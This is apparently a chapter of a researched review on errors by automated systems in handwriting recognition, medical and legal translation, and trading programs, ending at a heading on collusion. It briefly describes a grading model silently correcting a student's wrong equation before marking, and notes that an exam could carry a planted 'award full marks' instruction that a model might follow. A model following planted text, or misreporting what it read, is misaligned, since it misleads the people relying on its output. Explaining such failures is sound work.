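Generative History found no invented passages in its test, though 61% of Gemini's errors made the text more probable. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Gardella and colleagues, who worked with damaged microfilm and, for privacy reasons, used only models they could run themselves. Layout also matters. In *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive*, a test on Chinese newspapers of the 1940s, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 made up historically plausible stories when they lost their place in a printed article.

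*Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* reports that some models could not transcribe readable letters because the letters did not form a real word. Others repeated a piece of text endlessly, an error that is at least easy to spot.

### Prescriptions, exams and ballots

Jacobs, dos Anjos Botas Beca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*, asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians to each copy out a list of ten medicines by hand. GPT-4.1, the best of three OpenAI models at reading the lists, scored a median of 38.5 points out of 40. It misread dose and frequency in 3% of simple entries, but in 35% of entries with "as needed" instructions.

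In one particularly worrying error, the model sometimes misread a 500 mg dose of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, as 30 mg. Ciprofloxacin does not come in that strength, and the model replaced it with gliclazide, a diabetes drug. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this to generative models' tendency to produce coherent output rather than a literal transcription. A pharmacy program that checks for impossible doses would probably have stopped "ciprofloxacin 30 mg", but "gliclazide 30 mg" looks like an ordinary prescription.

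In the Indian test, most of the invented medicine entries came from wrong inferences rather than misreadings, because the models had to work out the active ingredient from the brand name and often got it wrong. The two models that attempted the most hard-to-read fields also filled in the most fields that were blank on the page.

Simple rules can help when a model invents medicine names. Jayaraman's app drops any name that the recognised text does not support, and its rules together cut unsafe suggestions from 45 to 1 without removing a correct medicine. But another rule replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers found near the drug's name, and sometimes took them from a neighbouring prescription line. This rule caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines.

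None of these three studies followed a reading through to a patient. They are good evidence that readers make dangerous errors, but not that anyone has been hurt, or how often a pharmacist would catch the mistake first. (Why people let plausible errors through is a subject for a later section.)

In exam marking, a misread answer directly changes a student's mark. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) used 61 exams in which students had written 3,141 answers as single capital letters. The best model read 98.4% of them correctly when it was also given the expected answers. This hint works much like the language model in a decoder, because it biases the reading of an unclear letter towards the expected one. It cut the number of correct answers marked wrong from 52 to 14. With the same hint, however, another model, Grok 4.3, accepted 193 wrong answers, up from one.

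Under a sample grading scale, the best model would have lowered the grade on three exams and raised it on four. Grabowski considers full automation defensible because students can check their results and complain. Complaints will catch only errors that students notice and dislike, not grades that are too high.

Models that grade whole handwritten solutions can also overcorrect. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student wrote "3 + 2 = 6" and one run of the model silently corrected it before grading. Instructing the model not to correct errors solved the problem in that example, but not everywhere in the study.

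Software that checks signatures on postal ballots compares each signature with one on file and does not need to read it. A stricter threshold for a match rejects more genuine signatures, including some that have changed with age or illness, while a looser one accepts more forgeries. Whether a wrongly rejected voter loses their vote depends especially on whether election staff review the signature and contact the voter.

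### The Xerox scanners

The best-known case of altered digits involved Xerox scanners, not handwriting or recognition of any kind. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how he and others scanned a construction plan in July 2013 and noticed that the scan showed a smaller floor area for a large room than for the room beside it. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which someone spotted only because the numbers should have been in ascending order.

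Text recognition was switched off when Xerox scanners changed digits in documents. The fault was in the image compression. To save space, the software cuts a page into small patches, groups those that look alike and stores one patch for each group. If it groups a 6 with an 8 and stores the 8, the scan shows a crisp 8 where the 6 was. A blurred digit would have led people to check the original, but these looked perfect. A lossless form of the method also stores the differences between each patch and its replacement, a step Xerox seems to have left out.

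In a customer notice of 13 August, Xerox (2013) said substitutions were unlikely with factory settings and normal office documents. Kriesel had already reproduced them at the recommended compression setting and at a higher resolution than Xerox required. By his account, Xerox had confirmed the day before the notice that an eight-year-old software bug could affect every compression mode. Xerox began releasing patches on 22 August. The fault was in hundreds of thousands of machines, but Xerox had no central list of customers, and Kriesel could not establish how many machines were patched.

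He mentions wrong medicine doses and badly built bridges as possible results, but documents no injury. The case is still good evidence of how long such a fault can last, since these machines had been in offices for years before anyone made it public.

### Images made to fool a reader

Researchers also used handwritten digits in early studies of adversarial inputs, which someone alters on purpose so that a system misreads them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks misclassify images, including handwritten digits. Digit images suited these experiments because the standard ones have only 784 pixels (28 × 28).

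The simplest kind of classifier shows how this can happen. It gives each digit a score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of a pixel and $w_i$ its weight. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{784} |w_i|$$

If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a typical pixel adds only 0.005, but together the pixels add 3.9, which may be enough to give the wrong digit the highest score. Neural networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in a similar way.

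Researchers have since made digit readers much harder to fool by including altered images in the training data, though the protection works best against the kind and size of change used in training. The attack was never very practical for paper forms, because it requires control of the image after scanning, and anyone with that access could change the number itself. Someone filling in the form could instead write a 1 that passes for a 7. General-purpose models may be open to an easier attack, because they take instructions as text. A student could write "award full marks" on an exam paper, and the model might follow the instruction.

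## What goes wrong when a machine translates?

A handwriting recognition system weighs the ink on the page against the text that people usually write. A translation system likewise weighs the original sentence against sentences that are common in the other language, and it makes similar mistakes. A recipient who cannot read the original will have trouble noticing them.

### One probable word at a time

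A neural translator splits the original into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It then writes the translation from left to right. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the original $x$ and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of these:

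$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, x)$$

Large language models translate in much the same way, except that the original is part of the text they continue. Developers train a translation network by adjusting it to give human translations a higher probability.

The network can often predict the next word from the words it has already written, without using the original. After "take one tablet twice a", almost any English text continues with "day". The network gets so much practice at this that its output is usually grammatical even when it has learned little about the words in the original. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, describes an "illusion of quality", in which fluent and idiomatic text makes inaccuracies harder to detect.

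A translation can read fluently and still leave out part of the original. Suppose the correct translation has 20 words and the system gives each of them a probability of 0.8. After the twelfth word, where a clause ends, it gives the other 0.2 to stopping there. The complete translation has a probability of $0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115$, and the shortened one has $0.8^{12} \times 0.2 \approx 0.0137$. A system that searches for the most probable whole sentence will therefore drop the last eight words, and the result will still read as a complete sentence. Developers usually correct for length, for example by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of words. That would keep the last eight words here, but it is a rule of thumb and doesn't compare the meaning of the two sentences.

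Negation can get lost because training does not weight words by how much they matter. If the network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.1, the penalty is $-\log 0.1$ whether that word is "not" or "please". Other errors come from words with several meanings. In a hospital leaflet, "discharge" can mean going home or fluid from a wound, and a short heading may not provide enough context to tell which. If the original is garbled, or in a language the network had little training data for, the system may add statements that are not in the original. Biel considers this problem more pronounced in large language models than in older neural translators.

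Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, measured how some of these errors affect the plans of simulated people. Seven players, all run by a language model, negotiated in a version of the strategy game Diplomacy. Four wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with a translation model in between. In 46 cases the translator turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these reversals had more conflicts (a correlation of 0.34), but the reversals had almost no correlation with the automatic score for translation quality (0.08). One likely reason is that a few dozen wrong words barely change an average over all the messages. The translators were fairly small models, so the number of errors is weak evidence about commercial products. The weakness of the score matters beyond this study because developers use similar scores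 to compare systems.

### Discharge instructions in four languages

Hospitals send patients home with written instructions on how to take their medicines and when to come back. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested machine translation on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital gave families in 2023 and 2024. They used Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's purpose-built neural system. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred it to a large language model, which they feared might invent text.

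The machine and professional translators each translated all 34 sets of instructions into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Martos and colleagues divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators then graded every section without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. They scored the severity of errors from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect on care). The study counts scores of 1 to 3 as "clinically impactful", meaning the grader expected the error to at least delay care.

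| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In one example of a serious error, a list of what to expect after surgery included "changes in poetry" instead of "changes in sensation". In another, instructions for parents to check the position of a feeding tube before each meal referred to a "test tube" instead. A third translation kept the words "I do not feel good" but left out the advice to take rescue medicine. Martos and colleagues use these examples to explain their scale and do not say whether the machine or the professionals made the errors.

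In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made impactful errors in ten sections. The machine's ten were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' over four, though with so few cases this difference may be due to chance. The machine's Spanish was also less fluent. In the other three languages, the machine did worse than the professionals on every measure.

The professionals' error rates were surprisingly high by this standard, with more than half of their Chinese translations containing an error that could affect care. Perhaps the graders were strict, or professional translation is less safe than hospitals assume. Nobody tracked what happened to the families, so the percentages are based on translators' predictions of harm (and paediatricians' in doubtful cases), not on recorded injuries.

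Somali probably did worst because a system has so little Somali text to learn from, and even less with a good English translation. Many words appear too rarely in that text for the network to connect them firmly with their English counterparts. The hospital tried to improve the translator by giving it documents that professionals had translated, with 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small trial, only the Vietnamese translations improved. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali.

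### Other tests and newer models

In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found much more reassuring results for emergency-department instructions. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, and no more than 6% of the instruction sets had the potential to cause clinical harm. Khoong's early report from the same project, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, used 50 real instructions and put accuracy in Chinese at 94.6% for GPT and 89.5% for Google. In *Beyond translation*, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) reported accuracy in Russian of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google. They attribute the drop to the doctors' long, complicated sentences, not to a shortage of Russian text.

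The rates for Chinese differ enormously between two studies, at most 6% of instructions in one and 88% in the other. The systems and texts differed, but the grading probably explains a good part of the gap, because even professional translations into Chinese had impactful errors in 59% of instructions in the Seattle study. The absolute rates therefore depend heavily on who is grading. The comparison between machine and professional translation is more reliable, since the same graders judged both.

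In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) wrote four sets of instructions, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. In September 2024 they had three tools translate them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, but they had no professional translations to compare with. Average scores out of five were close: 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Microsoft Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. The hospital's translators found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google, many involving medical abbreviations, but none from ChatGPT-4. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because ChatGPT-4 produced only twelve translations. A system that makes a harmful error in one text out of five would still produce twelve translations without one about 7% of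 the time.

GPT-4o, a later model, did well in some languages and poorly in others. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) asked 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to rate translations of 20 real texts, without telling them where each translation came from. In Armenian, GPT-4o scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional translators. In Bengali, it scored 3.6, against 3.5. Researchers had often classed both languages as having too little digital text, so a hospital could not have predicted the difference from that classification and has to test each language separately.

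*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between systems. On dialogue from heart and lung clinics, medical interpreters gave GPT-4o a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 and Google Translate a median of 2. However, the design favoured GPT-4o. The researchers told it who was speaking and in what kind of clinic, but could not give Google Translate this information. They also selected only 40 of the 2,450 exchanges for grading, leaving out any on which all the systems agreed. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that Claude Sonnet's translations were clinically acceptable, with one case flagged because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions.

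Since these tests, developers have replaced most of the models, and Google has moved its translation app to Gemini. Error rates have probably fallen, but it is unclear by how much in Somali or Armenian.

### An arrest and an emergency line

Translation systems learn mostly from edited text, but people write to friends in dialect, in slang and with spelling mistakes. On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement near Jerusalem, with a greeting in Arabic. According to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man and released him after several hours of questioning.

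No officer who knew Arabic had read the post, Magid reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (2017). The bulldozer added to the suspicion, because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police confirmed that they had mistakenly arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. They would neither confirm nor deny the details the newspaper Haaretz had published, according to Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Facebook acknowledged the error and apologised.

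The cause is less certain. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log discussed it in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Several noted that the man had used a colloquial Arabic phrase, roughly "may He give them a good morning", which is one letter away from "may He slaughter them". Another found a rare dictionary meaning of the same verb, to attack in the morning. Both explanations fit a system that handles formal Arabic better than spoken Arabic. Facebook had announced a switch to neural translation that August, and one of its engineering managers said at the time that informal language made its task unusual, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

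Even a rare mistake of this kind matters if the police monitor many posts. Suppose they scan a million, of which ten contain real threats, and the software mistranslates one in 10,000 harmless posts as a threat. The officers will see about 100 false threats and at most ten real ones, so an Arabic speaker should check the original post before they arrest anybody.

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between formal and everyday language at an American emergency call centre. In late September 2025, two of the three researchers visited the centre, which serves a city of 900,000 people. It had started accepting text messages to 911 in 55 languages, with machine translation for the dispatchers. Two colleagues tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had difficulties.

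The system handled only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text almost always in Latin letters. The colleague who tested it was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Non-Latin scripts worked only through one phone company, AT&T.

Dispatchers see both the original message and the translation, but they usually cannot read the original. The sender sees neither the translation nor the name of the detected language, and is not told that a machine is translating. Both people can therefore miss a mistake that either would have noticed on the other's screen. The vendor had given the centre's staff no evaluation data. This was a brief trial by two people, and Court and colleagues do not report that any caller came to harm. But the Arabic and Nepali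 problems, which a list of 55 supported languages does not reveal, would affect most people who text in those languages.

### Asylum claims and courts

Asylum officials and judges compare what applicants say at different stages, so a mistranslation can look like a lie. In the best-known case, a woman who had fled Afghanistan said in her interviews that she had gone through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A US court rejected her claim because of the discrepancy, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the papers and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

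Accounts of the case differ. In an interview broadcast by OPB, an unnamed translator describes what appears to be the same case but says that the language was Dari, not Pashto. The AI Incident Database's summary, *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, says that an agency denied the claim and calls the translation error alleged. The story comes from translators who work with asylum seekers. They are well placed to find such errors, but they do not see the cases in which machine translation did no damage.

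Mohammed and colleagues had this case in mind when they tested whether translation models keep track of people. They took 360 short English passages, each about one person, and had native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Romanian count the people in the translations. The count was right in 87% to 89% of passages translated by Gemma 3, the most reliable of the four models. It was right in only 77% to 81% for EuroLLM, even though that model's quality scores were as good or slightly better. A common error was switching between "he" and "she", which made one person look like two. This is a different error from turning "I" into "we", but a judge could read either as a contradiction.

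Other asylum papers contained cruder errors. Business Day (2023) quotes a translator who worked with a Brazilian detained in California. An app had got the names of his city and state wrong and reversed sentences, and the form went to the court with those errors. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes a survivor of domestic violence who had written of abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss" but is also a common way to refer to one's father, a difference that could decide a claim based on family violence.

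*United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), one of the cases that Court and colleagues cite, is better documented. A police officer in Kansas had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. Because of the mistranslation, the judge ruled that the driver had not validly consented and barred the prosecution from using the drugs that the officer found.

An accurate translation can also cause trouble. Biel recalls that in 2017 the Norwegian oil company Statoil used a free online translator, which left contracts, dismissal letters and passwords searchable on Google.

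### When the alternative is no translation

People usually defend machine translation in hospitals by saying that patients would otherwise get no translation. Martos and colleagues write that a hospital may get a professional translation within two hours in exceptional circumstances, but that it usually takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Elaine Khoong, a doctor who has tested these systems since 2019, told Kurtzman, a writer at the University of California, about a patient with a neck injury who left the emergency department with a collar but didn't understand the need to wear it. The patient later came back carrying the collar and the instructions, which were in English.

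The Seattle figures allow a rough test of this defence. Let $e$ be the share of sections with a clinically impactful error, $b$ the benefit to the patient of a sound section, and $h$ the harm from a faulty one. If the patient would otherwise have nothing to read, machine translation is worthwhile when

$$(1-e)\,b > e\,h, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{h}{b} < \frac{1-e}{e}$$

In Spanish the limit is about 14, so the patient would still be better off with the translation even if a faulty section did 13 times as much harm as a sound one does good. The limit is about 1.5 in Vietnamese and 0.9 in Chinese. In Somali it is 0.09, so the translation is worthwhile only if a faulty section does less than a tenth as much harm as a sound one does good. That is hard to believe when graders expected the text to delay or impair care. The calculation is crude, because it treats all errors as equally serious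 and assumes that a faulty section has no value. Still, the defence is strong for this system's Spanish output and very weak for its Somali output.

Having no translation may also be safer than it seems. The patient with the collar came back to ask because they knew they could not read the instructions, whereas someone with a fluent but wrong translation would not have that reason to return.

Hospitals can also have a professional correct the machine's draft. Brewster and colleagues found that this took 7.1 minutes per text on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for a professional translation from scratch. Raters preferred the corrected drafts to the professional translations (46.5% against 28.4%). Armenian drafts needed so much repair that the professionals saved hardly any time. Somali drafts took only 3.9 minutes to correct, but the results were less accurate and less fluent than professional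 translations, so the professionals may have corrected too little.

The texts averaged 75 words, and a professional needed about a quarter of an hour to translate one. Most of the wait of several days must therefore come from ordering the work, waiting for a free translator and sending the text back. A hospital could remove much of this delay, with or without a machine, by putting a translator on call for its most common languages, though nobody may be available for a rare language at night.

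Outside hospitals, the defence of machine translation depends on the alternatives. The 911 centre already had interpreters for voice calls and used them about 4,000 times in 2024, so a caller who can speak safely has a better option than texting through a machine, though someone hiding from a violent partner may not. An asylum application can usually wait a few days for a translator, but a detained applicant with no money or contacts may never find one. The Israeli police could have asked an Arabic speaker to read the post before making the arrest.

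## How do trading programs damage markets and their owners?

A trading program, unlike a translation system, acts on its own output, and other programs react within a fraction of a second. It can ruin its owner or disrupt a market by following its rules in conditions its makers did not plan for. A program that learns can also find a strategy that earns money by making the market work worse for everyone else.

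### Orders, liquidity and execution programs

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a list of the prices and quantities at which people are offering to buy and sell. Suppose buyers want 100 contracts at €50.00, 100 at €49.90 and 100 at €49.80. Someone who sells 50 contracts gets €50.00 for each, but someone who sells 300 at once gets €49.90 on average and leaves only buyers offering less than €49.80. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. Big investors try to avoid moving it by using an execution algorithm, a program that splits an investor's large order into small ones, sets the size and timing of each, and sends them out over minutes or hours.

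### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulators for futures and shares. It begins at 2:32 p.m., when a large fund manager started to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a future whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

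The manager's execution program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. It did so "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly, bought contracts from the fund manager and soon sold them on, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the manager's program sold faster. Tying sales to volume sounds cautious because heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the trading was between these firms' programs.

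A small model shows when this gets out of hand. Let $B$ be the number of contracts that everybody else would trade in a minute anyway. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands another $k$ times before the minute is over. If $V_t$ is the volume in minute $t$, then

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,(1+k)\,V_t$$

Take $B = 10{,}000$. If nobody resells anything ($k = 0$), volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute and the program sells about 990 of them, which does no damage. With five resales per contract, volume settles at about 21,700. With fifteen, $0.09 \times 16 = 1.44$, and volume keeps growing:

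| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Contracts the program sells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 24,400 | 2,196 |
| 3 | 45,136 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 74,996 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 117,994 | 10,619 |

The loop grows without limit once $k$ passes about 10, because $0.09\,(1+k)$ is then greater than 1. The rule does not slow the program down as the price falls.

The real loop grew more slowly than the one in the last example. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, which at 9% of volume implies that roughly 30,000 contracts were traded per minute on average. Resales raised the program's quota, but so did sales by frightened investors acting for their own reasons, because the program counted those trades too and sold more.

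The most intense trading came just before the price reached its low. High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1%. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

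By that time the fall had spread to individual shares. Traders who profit from gaps between the future and the underlying shares had bought cheap futures and sold shares. Falling share prices set off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. If a small investor's stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for $20, the sale stood because the price was only 50% off, even though the share price soon recovered.

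The same fund manager had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, rejected the official account. *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010) reproduces part of its reply. CME said the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran.

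These percentages are weak evidence that the sale was harmless. The designers had set the program to stay at around 9% of volume, so its share would have been about the same in a crash as in a calm market. If much of the remaining 91% was the same contracts being traded back and forth, the fund manager accounted for far more than 9% of the contracts that somebody eventually had to keep.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When only a few contracts remain at the best price, these traders' programs often take the last ones before slower traders can, and the price moves to the next level. This brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders and speeds up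 the fall.

They also suspected that this habit raises the cost of staying in the market for traditional market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. They could not measure the cost because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. Their paper and the official report are not fully independent, because the regulators based part of the report on an early draft of the paper.

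Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), he noted that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce by mid-afternoon.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price and to move them whenever the price moved. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His plea established that he manipulated the market, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash.

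All of these explanations can be partly right. Sarao's orders could have made buyers warier, and a seller that ignored price would do more damage in a market with few buyers. The crash therefore resembles the normal accidents that Perrow described, in which parts that work as intended combine to cause a failure.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital's accident of 1 August 2012 is easier to explain because the fault lay in one firm's software. Knight, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

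Knight's router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg had once done part of this work. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had used a counter to track how many shares it had traded, so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

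In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

When trading began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. A router filling a 1,000-share order 100 shares at a time needs a counter to stop it after ten purchases; otherwise it keeps buying. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. That is about 1.9 million shares per order and nearly 1,500 trades a second.

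Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

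Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened that morning, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.

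Knight's technicians made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because Power Peg then started on those servers too. They had understandably suspected the new code, since the trouble began on its first day. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so they searched for the fault while the router was still trading, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

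Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The SEC criticised Knight for changing only the system involved and not checking whether others could also send mistaken orders. The $12 million penalty for the later incident (SEC, 2013) was a small fraction of what Knight lost in it. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

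### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of the index that the basket copied. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit cost nearly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

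The trader did check the value before going on. But according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. The value field therefore showed −58,000,000, exactly the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million, when a blank field would have been much safer.

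A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all those that a trader could dismiss. Another window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". What happened to the order after that depended mainly on automatic limits:

| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
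| Left after limits that traders could not override | 291 | $196 billion |
| Left after rejections for missing data and closed markets | 284 | $189 billion |
| Never suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled, from 283 of the 284 orders | | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm also limited the damage, because it was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. It sold less than 1% of the order it had received in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the sale. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

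A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order at the start. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none. Another safeguard suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

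The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time but had not followed an order through all of them. Such a test could have revealed that a missing price in one system led to a misleading number on the trader's screen. Britain's two financial regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

The fund manager's selling program, Knight's router and Citigroup's order system all followed rules that people had written; none had learned its behaviour from data. Some high-frequency traders in 2010 may have fitted their programs to past prices, but the explanations of the crash do not depend on this. The three accidents are good evidence of the harm that speed and missing limits can do, though not of what a program might learn to do. A learned program trading through the same systems would face the same dangers.

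### How a program learns to trade

Reinforcement learning, which trained the boat that circled for points, can also train trading programs. The program observes the state of the market, such as the last price, and chooses an action, such as buying five units. It then receives a reward, usually the profit.

In a simple version called Q-learning, the program keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each trade it adjusts one entry:

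$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just received and $s'$ is the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the latest result moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the trade earns 20 and the best estimate in the new state is 60. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the latest result is worth $20 + 0.9 \times 60 = 74$, and the new estimate is $(1 - 0.1) \times 50 + 0.1 \times 74 = 52.4$.

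Early on, the program often explores by picking actions at random. Later it mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value. It receives no information about who else is in the market or why a trade made money.

### Collusion without communication

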